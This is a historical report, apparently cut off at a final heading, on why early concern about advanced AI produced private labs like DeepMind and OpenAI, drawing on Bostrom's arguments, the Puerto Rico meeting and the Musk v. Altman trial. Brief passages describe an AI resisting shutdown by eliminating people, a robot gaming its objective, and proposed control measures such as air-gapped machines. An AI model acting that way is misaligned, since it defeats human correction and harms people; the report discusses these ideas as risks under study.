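# Why early concern about advanced AI produced private labs rather than public institutions

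## Who was worried about advanced AI in 2014, and what did they want done?

Concern about advanced artificial intelligence became an organised cause in 2014 and 2015. A small group of philosophers, computer scientists and technology entrepreneurs had come to think that people would probably build machines as capable as themselves, perhaps within decades, and that the result could be catastrophic. Some of them went on to lead the effort to build such machines, at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in January 2014, and at OpenAI, a charity that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started in San Francisco in December 2015. No government founded or ran either. By contrast, the US government built the first atomic bombs, and European states jointly fund CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

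Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. DeepMind and OpenAI both stated it as their goal. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A private lab is a research company or charity that private persons own or govern, so OpenAI counts as one even in its years as a pure nonprofit. A public institution is a body that one or more states founded, mainly fund or govern, such as a national laboratory or CERN. This report treats universities, state or private, as a separate category.

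Deep learning made AGI seem less remote. It trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. For each example, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can label photographs or play video games. Few people knew how to train large networks well, since most of the field had ignored them until about 2012, and companies bid hard for those who did. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Musk in February 2016 that one researcher he hoped to hire was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. Training also takes compute, or processing power, which labs in this period mostly counted in graphics processors (GPUs). Compute became the tighter limit only gradually. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder,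 told Musk in July 2017 that until very recently nobody could speed up a single experiment by spreading it over many GPUs, so academics had much the same effective compute as industry. By then, he estimated, Google's Brain team had around 100,000 GPUs. A new lab mainly needed people in 2014, but within three years it also needed a great deal of hardware.

### The argument and the people who made it

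Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the worry its most influential form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His argument rests mainly on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not want anything that people would recognise as sensible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with quite different final goals would seek many of the same means, including survival, resources, greater intelligence and protection of their goals from change. Bostrom's stock example is a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips, which could harm people without any malice. He told an interviewer that such a machine might eliminate people to stop them from switching it off, and might also use their atoms for paperclips (Bostrom 2014,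 *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*).

Bostrom also thought the last stretch might go fast. He treated the growth of a system's intelligence as depending on a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a machine can do AI research, its ability adds to the optimization power, and each gain helps produce the next. One project might then pull so far ahead that it could get its way worldwide. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) considered this possibility unsettled but worth serious study, and collected the objections to it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little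 evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that complexity might limit machines in the same way it limits human brains.

This dispute is important because if one project can take a decisive lead, it matters enormously who runs it, and a worried person has a reason to try to be first. That reason is much weaker if progress is spread over many groups.

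Brundage also noticed that Bostrom offered little concrete advice in the book on what society should do. Bostrom did propose a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. But a reader who was convinced came away with a research problem and an ideal, and no clear idea of which institution should do the work.

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, shared the concern and gave it credibility among computer scientists. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, led the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that began in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's charity, had worked on the mathematics of safe AI for years, and Cambridge had a new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). These organisations were small. GiveWell,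 a charity evaluator, was considering whether to recommend the field to donors. Its overview *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557 and the Oxford institute's annual budget at about $1 million.

The entrepreneurs had far more money and a larger audience. Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark that the Financial Times quoted in *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and trains startups. He wrote in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a pair of essays, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". DeepMind's founders were Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.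 Legg, who was already trying to build AGI for a living, had called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century", according to *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an online primer. According to the same primer, an ethics board at Google was a condition of DeepMind's sale.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and its open letter

The Future of Life Institute brought most of these people together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. All three DeepMind founders sat on the organising committee, with Russell, Tegmark and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the meeting along with the institute and CSER. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on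 subjects from the labour market to the date of human-level AI. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel. Sutskever, who was still at Google, also attended.

The last session dealt with law, and its organisers asked about liability for self-driving cars and about military systems. Google's general counsel was on the panel. The programme listed no speaker or panellist with a government affiliation. Any agreement among the participants was mainly between researchers, entrepreneurs and donors.

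An open letter followed on 11 January with more than 70 initial signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 8,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Bostrom, Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever. It also lists leading researchers whom few people then counted as alarmed, such as Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Google. The signatories recommended more research to make sure that "increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They neither asked any government to regulate developers nor proposed a new laboratory, public or private.

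The details are in a companion paper. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the technical work under four headings:

- Verification asks whether a system provably meets its specification.
- Validity asks whether the specification was the right one. A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible can satisfy it by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over.
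- Security covers manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks how people can correct a system once it is running.

For the longer term, they worried about systems that rewrite themselves. Ordinary proof methods run into Gödel's incompleteness theorem here, because a formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that an equally powerful successor is reliable. They argued that people did not have to believe AGI was near to take this seriously. The chance only had to be more than negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They treated government mostly as a subject for study. In the paper, they mentioned law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission and asked which policies would be worth examining and by what criteria.

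Journalists made the letter sound stronger than it was. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, described a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control. The letter contains no such pledge, and its mildness probably explains much of its support. GiveWell, whose staff attended the conference, was unsure how far the signatories meant to endorse the worry about losing control of advanced AI. The letter is good evidence that safety research had become respectable by January 2015, but not that thousands of researchers feared a catastrophe.

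### Three different aims

Some people who worried about advanced AI wanted to restrain its developers, some wanted to fund safety research, and some wanted AGI to be built first by people they considered safer. Musk more or less wanted all three.

In early 2015, Altman published essays calling on the US government, and all others, to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He proposed a new agency to monitor companies' work, along with compulsory safeguards. He and Musk also discussed a public letter in favour of regulation that year. Bostrom's view is less clear. Reason's *How To Thwart A Robot Apocalypse*, an October 2014 article, reported that he believed AI research should slow dramatically until people knew how to control the result. A few weeks earlier, he had called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle" because there was no prospect of anyone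 stopping. The statements are compatible if he wanted a delay but saw no way to get it. GiveWell, part of the same circle, judged in August 2015 that advocating regulation would be premature because people did not understand the risks or the policy options well enough.

Safety research was the aim with the broadest support. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) thought the most useful step at that stage was to enlarge the tiny field that studied how to control a superintelligence, partly for the results and partly to have able people in place when the problem became clearer. Russell, Tegmark and MIRI wanted the same, and nearly everyone at the Puerto Rico conference could agree to it. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported within weeks of the conference that Musk had given $10 million for this research.

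The wish to build AGI first came from pessimism about stopping it. Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. DeepMind's founders had been working on AI for years by then. Their condition about an ethics board suggests that they too cared who would control the result, though they evidently thought Google could be made a safe enough owner. The case for being first is considerably stronger if takeoff is fast. Altman made this connection in his essays, where he said he thought that what happens with the first such system would be very important.

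Building first can work against the other two aims. When OpenAI appeared, Altman defended its plan to spread AI widely by arguing that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on a blog with many risk-concerned readers, objected that Altman and Musk talked about who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. To someone who thinks the main danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, each additional capable builder adds to the danger. The same dispute arose inside OpenAI. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified about a staff meeting on Musk's departure in February 2018, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a daily account of the 2026 trial. Achiam understood Musk to be planning a race to AGI because he feared someone else would get it and misuse it. Achiam told Musk that this looked reckless,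 and Musk called him a jackass.

The aims also call for different institutions, which matters for explaining why the labs were private. Restraining developers requires a state, or at least an agreement that developers will honour. Safety research needs only a funder and somewhere to work, and either could be public or private. Building AGI requires an organisation with researchers and compute, which a government could in principle have founded. A request that government regulate or monitor developers (an oversight request) therefore differs from a request that it develop advanced AI or pay someone to do so (a build request). Altman's essays plainly make an oversight request. They also ask for public research money for groups that follow the rules, which goes some way towards a build request, but they do not ask the state to run a laboratory. Evidence that somebody warned a government about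 AI does not show that the government turned down a chance to build it.

### From DeepMind's sale to the capped-profit company

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind, for a reported $400 million. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears later in the year.
- January 2015: The Puerto Rico meeting takes place, the open letter comes out, and Musk makes his gift for safety research.
- Early 2015: Altman publishes his call for regulation.
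- 25 May 2015: Altman asks Musk whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI".
- 11 December 2015: The founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- Summer 2017: OpenAI's leaders conclude that they need far more money and negotiate over a for-profit company. The talks collapse on 20 September, with Musk's demand for control the main obstacle.
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns have a ceiling and the nonprofit keeps control. Microsoft begins investing that year, and had put in $13 billion by 2023, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

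### Musk v. Altman

Much of the private record of these years became public because Musk sued OpenAI. He had given it about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). In 2024 he brought the case that went to trial, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He said they had turned a charity into a business for their own profit, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his gifts had come without conditions, that he had supported a for-profit arm provided he could control it, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

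The litigation made public emails that Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever exchanged from 2015 to 2018, as well as text messages and Brockman's private journal. OpenAI published further emails on its website in March and December 2024. In spring 2026, Musk, Altman and Brockman testified before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. An advisory jury's finding does not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury did not decide on Microsoft's part, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly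 by trying to hire away its staff. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise, so a historian cannot rely on a verdict to settle what they intended in 2015. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the correspondents wrote them at the time, mostly to persuade one another. The testimony came about a decade later from people with a great deal at stake; Achiam told the court that he held more than $50 million of OpenAI. The emails still need some care, because lawyers and litigants chose which ones to release, parts are blacked out, and a sentence in one message from September 2017 differs slightly between the court exhibit and the copy on OpenAI's website. They also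 cover only a handful of people. If one of the founders sounded out an official by phone, the emails might well contain no record of it.

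## Why was DeepMind a company, and what became of its attempts at outside control?

Demis Hassabis planned to start an AI company well before he had the means. He said on DeepMind's podcast that he had had one in mind "from a long time ago" and had worked backwards from it. He designed computer games as a teenager, studied computer science, ran a games studio and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. At University College London he met Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis was on machine superintelligence. They founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a family friend of Hassabis's who had worked in charities and public policy.

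Both scientists could have stayed in universities, but they chose a company mainly for the funding. A university researcher usually depends on modest grants for separate projects, each of which has to produce publishable results within a few years, whereas the founders wanted one large team to work on one problem for as long as it took. A company could raise more money, hire faster, and offer shares as well as salaries. Reputation also mattered. Legg, who later gave a talk on the founding titled *From academia to industry*, has recalled that a researcher who talked about general AI in those years risked looking like a crank. In a 2026 interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis similarly recalled that almost nobody was working on AI in 2010 and that most people thought it was a dead end.

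That neglect was an opportunity for an entrepreneur. In remarks that Fortune (2026) published, Hassabis said he had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for its first four or five years, and he thought American firms were overlooking the talent in Britain. He was speaking in hindsight, after DeepMind had succeeded, and he understated how much other work was under way. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio all had university groups working on neural networks at the time, though hardly anyone with a budget was trying to build AGI.

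### The first investors

DeepMind's founders got their first backing from someone among the people who already took superintelligence seriously. They sought seed money at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was then a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute. He invested after hesitating to put money into a British company, according to another Substack essay on the biography, also called *Book Review*.

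Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn also invested. Musk said in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Tallinn also wanted to stay close to the people building it, but his part was smaller than many accounts suggest. He corrected a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that he had not invested in the first round, that his fund had joined the second and third, and that it had ended up with about 1% of the company.

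A stake of that size gives an investor information and a chance to be heard, but no power to stop anything. The investors who were worried about AI risk helped create the leading AGI company but could not decide who would own it next.

### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and large companies had noticed. It also needed money. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) reports that DeepMind's venture investors went back on funding commitments shortly before the sale to Google. That is a thin source for a serious charge, but the need for funding is better supported. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, treats the sale as a way to secure long-term funding.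 Venture funds want to sell their stake within several years, and the founders expected AGI to take decades.

Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down. He later said one reason was that Google, unlike Facebook, was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines. Musk tried unsuccessfully to stop Google from buying DeepMind.

Press reports of the price varied, partly because some were in dollars and some in pounds. The lowest figure was $400 million. Another report gave £400 million, or roughly $650 million at the exchange rate of the time. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, gives the same price. Hassabis's share was $136 million.

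The founders obtained at least three conditions: DeepMind would stay in London, Google would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons or other military purposes, and Google would set up an ethics and safety board. Of the three founders, Suleyman was the most eager for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's biography. The founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed, since they could still walk away. Afterwards, every condition depended on Google's willingness to keep it, or on someone enforcing a contract against their own employer.

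The military condition did not last. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, a 2025 interview, says that the pledge "is no more" and that Google sells services including DeepMind's AI to the U.S. and Israeli militaries.

### What is known about the ethics board

The public first learned of the board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Hassabis then acknowledged it, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported his remarks in 2014. Two years later, in an interview reproduced in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he described it as an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and said that their names would probably be made public "shortly". He also said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments.

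Three years after the sale, DeepMind was still refusing to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met, according to a press report reprinted in the blog post *Deep Mind* (2018).

The documented record shows only that the board existed, how Hassabis described its members, and that the company said nothing more about it. Accounts of its meetings come from reporting. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a single meeting, held at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015. Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, its chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Musk came away thinking the exercise worthless, and within months he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. Parmy Olson, a journalist who has covered DeepMind for years, describes the same meeting in her 2024 book *Supremacy*. If both accounts are right, the board had already stopped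 working when Hassabis was promising to name its members. DeepMind may also have had a second, purely internal group by 2016, and nothing public rules that out.

The board's powers are similarly uncertain. In a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, Hal Hodson reported that the founders and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, which gave the board control over any AGI that DeepMind might create. Hodson relied on an unnamed source, and neither company has published the text. Such an agreement would be much stronger than an advisory panel, but it would have no effect until somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and DeepMind and Google were the obvious candidates to make that decision.

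DeepMind did once accept outside review in which the reviewers' names and findings were public. Its health division had obtained the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust, and in 2017 the UK data regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law by handing them over. By then DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers for the division, led by the former MP Julian Huppert. The panel published two annual reports, which included some criticism. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its main health product would move to Google, and the panel ended. The reviewers could examine and criticise DeepMind's work, but they had no say in the decision to move it to Google.

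### The "global interest company"

The founders meanwhile looked for a way to put DeepMind itself beyond Google's full control. They got an opportunity in August 2015, when Google announced a new parent company, Alphabet, which would hold Google and its more speculative ventures as separate subsidiaries. DeepMind's leaders began to negotiate for more autonomy within this structure, and their ambitions grew.

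Much of what is public about the talks comes from Olson, first in a May 2021 Wall Street Journal article and then in *Supremacy*. She relied heavily on people who had taken part or worked at DeepMind, most of them unnamed. According to her article, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a 2017 retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company". They meant the phrase, which has no legal meaning, to convey that their technology would affect the whole world and that its owner should answer to more than shareholders.

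The legal form they later pursued was real enough. A company limited by guarantee is a British structure, common among charities, that has no shareholders. Its members each promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and directors run it. Nobody owns shares that could be sold or that would entitle them to the profits. Under the plan Olson describes, the parts would have fitted together as follows:

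- DeepMind would become a separate organisation of this kind, with a board that included independent directors. In *Supremacy*, the founders hope to recruit former political leaders.
- Alphabet would go on paying for the research.
- In return, Alphabet would receive an exclusive licence to use the technology.
- The licence would exclude certain uses, such as weapons and surveillance.

In 2019 DeepMind registered a company called DeepMind Labs Limited and a new holding company with Companies House, the UK's public register. Former employees told Olson that these were preparations for the separation. The filings confirm that the companies existed, but not their purpose.

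Even if the plan had gone through, DeepMind would have remained a private lab. Former statesmen on a board do not represent their states, and no government or international organisation would have been entitled to a seat. The plan would have ended Alphabet's ownership, a major change, but DeepMind would still have depended on Alphabet's money and computers. An independent board that refused Alphabet something important would have had to consider how to keep the research going the following year. OpenAI's nonprofit later had a similar problem with Microsoft.

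In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over, according to Fudzilla's account of Olson's article. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that DeepMind's proposals had included a partial spin-out. The founders had asked for a check on Google in 2014, but Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would now review DeepMind's work.

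Neither side has publicly explained the decision in detail, so the reasons given here are partly inference. AI had become central to Google's business. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, called the technology key to the company's future, and it would have been odd for him to give up ownership of the best-known laboratory in the field while still covering its large losses. Alphabet also had little to gain, because it already owned everything the proposed licence would have given it, without the licence's restrictions on use. DeepMind's leaders could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave behind the patents, the code and the computers. Suleyman, the founder who had pushed hardest for outside oversight, had gone on leave in 2019 and then moved to Google.

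In spring 2019, Google announced an external council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees and others objected to some of the members. That experience gave Google's executives a reason besides money to be wary of outside boards, and it probably hurt DeepMind's attempts at outside control.

Alphabet then brought DeepMind closer. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind, and gave the combined unit the job of building Gemini, Google's main commercial model. In its report for 2024, the British company describes itself as a supplier of specialist research and development services to the rest of the group. It lists among its business risks that other group companies may fail to attract and keep talented staff. These ties would make DeepMind hard to separate from Alphabet again.

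### Hassabis and a CERN for AI

Hassabis has repeatedly said he would prefer the last stage of the work to happen outside DeepMind. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that he would like to see an international body modelled on CERN for research into AI safety, preceded by one similar to the UN's climate panel. In early 2025 he broadened this to a "CERN for AGI", alongside an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. He answered, "I think so," and said it had always been his dream that scientists would collaborate as AGI came near. He again described an international CERN for the final steps.

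He has said just as consistently that the obstacle is getting countries to cooperate. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and pointed to climate policy as a sign of how badly international agreement was going. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. According to Fortune, he said in April 2026 that he had a "gnawing feeling" that building AGI safely mattered more than the commercial race, but that DeepMind was only one of several competitors and international cooperation was very hard.

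The independence talks are the best evidence that he meant some of this. He and his co-founders spent years on them and risked antagonising the company that funded DeepMind, which people do not usually do for show. But the plan they negotiated was for a self-governing laboratory under licence to Alphabet, whereas a CERN is set up by states, which create it by treaty, pay for it and appoint its council. The dated statements in favour of a CERN come from 2023 and later, when DeepMind was already merging into Google's product organisation or had finished doing so. He may "always" have hoped for one privately, but DeepMind is not known to have proposed one to a government in its first decade.

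His conditions also make the preference easy to hold. He would pause if everybody paused, and he would hand over the final steps if an international body existed to take them. No company can meet either condition alone, so he can sincerely want both and keep competing. A defender would answer that if DeepMind stopped by itself, less careful people might finish the job. That is a reasonable argument, and Sam Altman made the same one in 2015 for starting a rival to Google.

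On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he told staff he believed AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. By his own account, the time for the CERN had more or less arrived. Daily control passed to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports directly to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. On the same day Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to co-found a separate company. He told the New York Times that being outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had sought the same freedom without leaving Google.

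### A private lead before the public appeals

The order of events limits what DeepMind's history can explain. Google owned the company by January 2014, a year before the Puerto Rico meeting and before Altman's essays asking governments to regulate. DeepMind's researchers published their Atari work in *Nature* in February 2015, and their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016. Anyone who took the subject to a government after that was asking it to restrain or catch up with a company that already had the researchers, the computers and a rich owner. A state could probably have started its own laboratory most cheaply between 2010 and 2013, when DeepMind was small and Hassabis felt he had the field to himself. He and Legg say they started a company because of the limits of academic life and the sums that investors could offer, and they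 do not describe a government turning them down.

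## What did people worried about AI ask governments to do, and how did governments answer?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman made the best-known requests for oversight of these years. Musk first suggested regulation in October 2014, nine months after he failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and he was still asking for it in July 2017. Altman published the only detailed proposal in early 2015. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels considered the subject, and some of them wrote openly about machines that might surpass people. None of them regulated the development of such machines in this period.

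### From a remark at MIT to a five-point plan

Musk made his first known request for regulation in passing. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was answering an audience question at an MIT conference on 24 October 2014 when he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him as adding, "I'm increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight." He thought this oversight might be national and international, to make sure that people did not do "something very foolish". He then compared AI research to summoning a demon, which was a more quotable remark. He did not say who should provide the oversight or what powers they would need.

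Altman's two essays came out on 25 February and 2 March 2015. He had planned to write only about what to do, but people who read his drafts convinced him that he first had to explain the danger. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he largely followed Bostrom's argument, and wrote that a machine could harm people without wishing them ill, just as people wash bacteria off their hands without malice. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", and found it hard to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away.

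The request itself is in the second essay. "The US government, and all other governments, should regulate the development of SMI," wrote Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, using his own abbreviation for superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted regulation to do five things:

- Regulators would look around the world for groups that were training such an intelligence or getting significant help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how.
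- Developers would have to take precautions once they passed "a certain checkpoint". His examples were computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code.
- The first superhuman system would have to follow built-in rules. It could not harm humanity, it would detect rival systems but leave them alone, and it would otherwise have no effect on the world.
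- Groups that complied would get generous research funding, above all for safety research.
- Regulators would start a longer-term plan for how people could live alongside such machines.

Altman wanted a new agency because, he wrote, the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community". Less than two years earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed how much internet traffic the National Security Agency collected. Altman expected the law to work largely through financing, since most venture firms and large companies do not want to break major laws. He also cited the US government's classification of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, as a precedent for state control of private research.

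Altman conceded that his proposals were "not nearly specific enough" and called them the beginning of a conversation. Nobody knew how to build the rules in his third point into a machine, and he doubted that the precautions in his second point would prevent anything except accidents. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* covered the essay on the day it appeared. Later that week, Dataconomy presented him as one more celebrity with the same worry in the headline *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

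Altman thanked several people for comments, including Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Five months later, GiveWell concluded that it was too early to lobby for regulation. So not everyone worried about AI risk agreed with Altman, and an official who asked experts for their opinions in 2015 would have heard that disagreement.

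### Musk's meeting with Obama

Musk testified that he also met Barack Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn him about AI", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, used the meeting to explain why OpenAI existed. Molo told the jurors that Musk had lobbied governments, "but the government was not stepping up", and so he "felt he had to do something", as reported in *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*, an account of the opening day.

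William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, doubted the story and asked Musk whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, add that he asked about press reports or statements from the White House. Musk does not name any in either account.

Musk was telling this story more than five years before he sued, so he did not invent it for the trial. *Don't blame the dagga* (TimesLIVE, 2018) reported that he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan about speaking to Obama directly. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reported a post in which Musk said he had used his only one-to-one meeting with Obama to push for AI regulation. The date of the meeting is less certain, since Mollman mentions a dinner in February 2015 and Walter Isaacson's biography puts the private meeting in May. Isaacson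 quotes Musk as saying that Obama "got it", but Musk realised that the president was not going to do anything about it.

All of these accounts come from Musk. Obama said in September 2026 that he had followed AI for more than a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026), which fits Musk's story but doesn't confirm it. The meeting probably did touch on AI. It is harder to establish what Musk asked for, because he has described it both as a warning and as a call for regulation. The difference matters because a president can respond to a warning just by agreeing with it. In none of these versions did Musk bring a draft bill or name an agency.

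### The regulation letter

Altman and Musk also planned a written appeal. The fullest account of its origin is in Musk's first complaint against OpenAI, which he filed in a California state court in February 2024 and later withdrew. According to the complaint, Altman proposed an open letter to the US government in March 2015, the month of his second essay, and the two men began asking prominent people to sign it. Demis Hassabis heard about the letter in April and contacted Musk, who defended the plan. Musk told him that regulation could help AI in the long run, since a disaster without any oversight might lead governments to ban the research.

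The complaint adds that Hassabis announced the first meeting of Google's ethics board five days after this exchange. Musk's lawyers called the board a façade intended to slow regulation. They inferred this from the timing and Musk's impression of the meeting, but Google may simply have been acting belatedly on a promise it made when it bought DeepMind.

On 24 June 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan for the laboratory that became OpenAI. Field describes the email, one of the first exhibits the court released, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Most of it deals with staff, premises and governance, but at the end Altman turned to "the regulation letter". He thought it best to wait until the laboratory had got going and then release the letter himself, with a message saying that the work had made him think about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave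 Musk's name off, and he suspected that more people would be willing to support the letter once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

Altman appears never to have published the letter he and Musk began. The founders did not mention regulation when they announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, and no such letter followed. Musk's lawyers wrote in the 2024 complaint that the letter came out in October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, but they cited the Future of Life Institute's letter from the Puerto Rico meeting, which had appeared before Altman and Musk began theirs.

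One tactical reason to wait was that a demand to restrain Google would carry more weight from someone who ran a laboratory and offered to accept the same restraints. A less flattering explanation is that Altman was about to recruit researchers, and a public call for constraints might have put them off. The email does not show which of these mattered more, or whether he lost interest once he had a laboratory to run.

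Either way, the delay weakens Molo's version of events. Altman and Musk never sent the letter, so no government turned it down. They put off their most organised appeal to the state so that they could start the laboratory first. If Isaacson's date is right, Musk had come away from Obama discouraged a few weeks earlier, which may be why he agreed so readily. Altman had given a different reason in his May email, where he wrote that he doubted anyone could stop AI. He also promised there that their project would "aggressively support all regulation", so he did not regard the laboratory and the appeal to government as alternatives.

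### Musk and the governors

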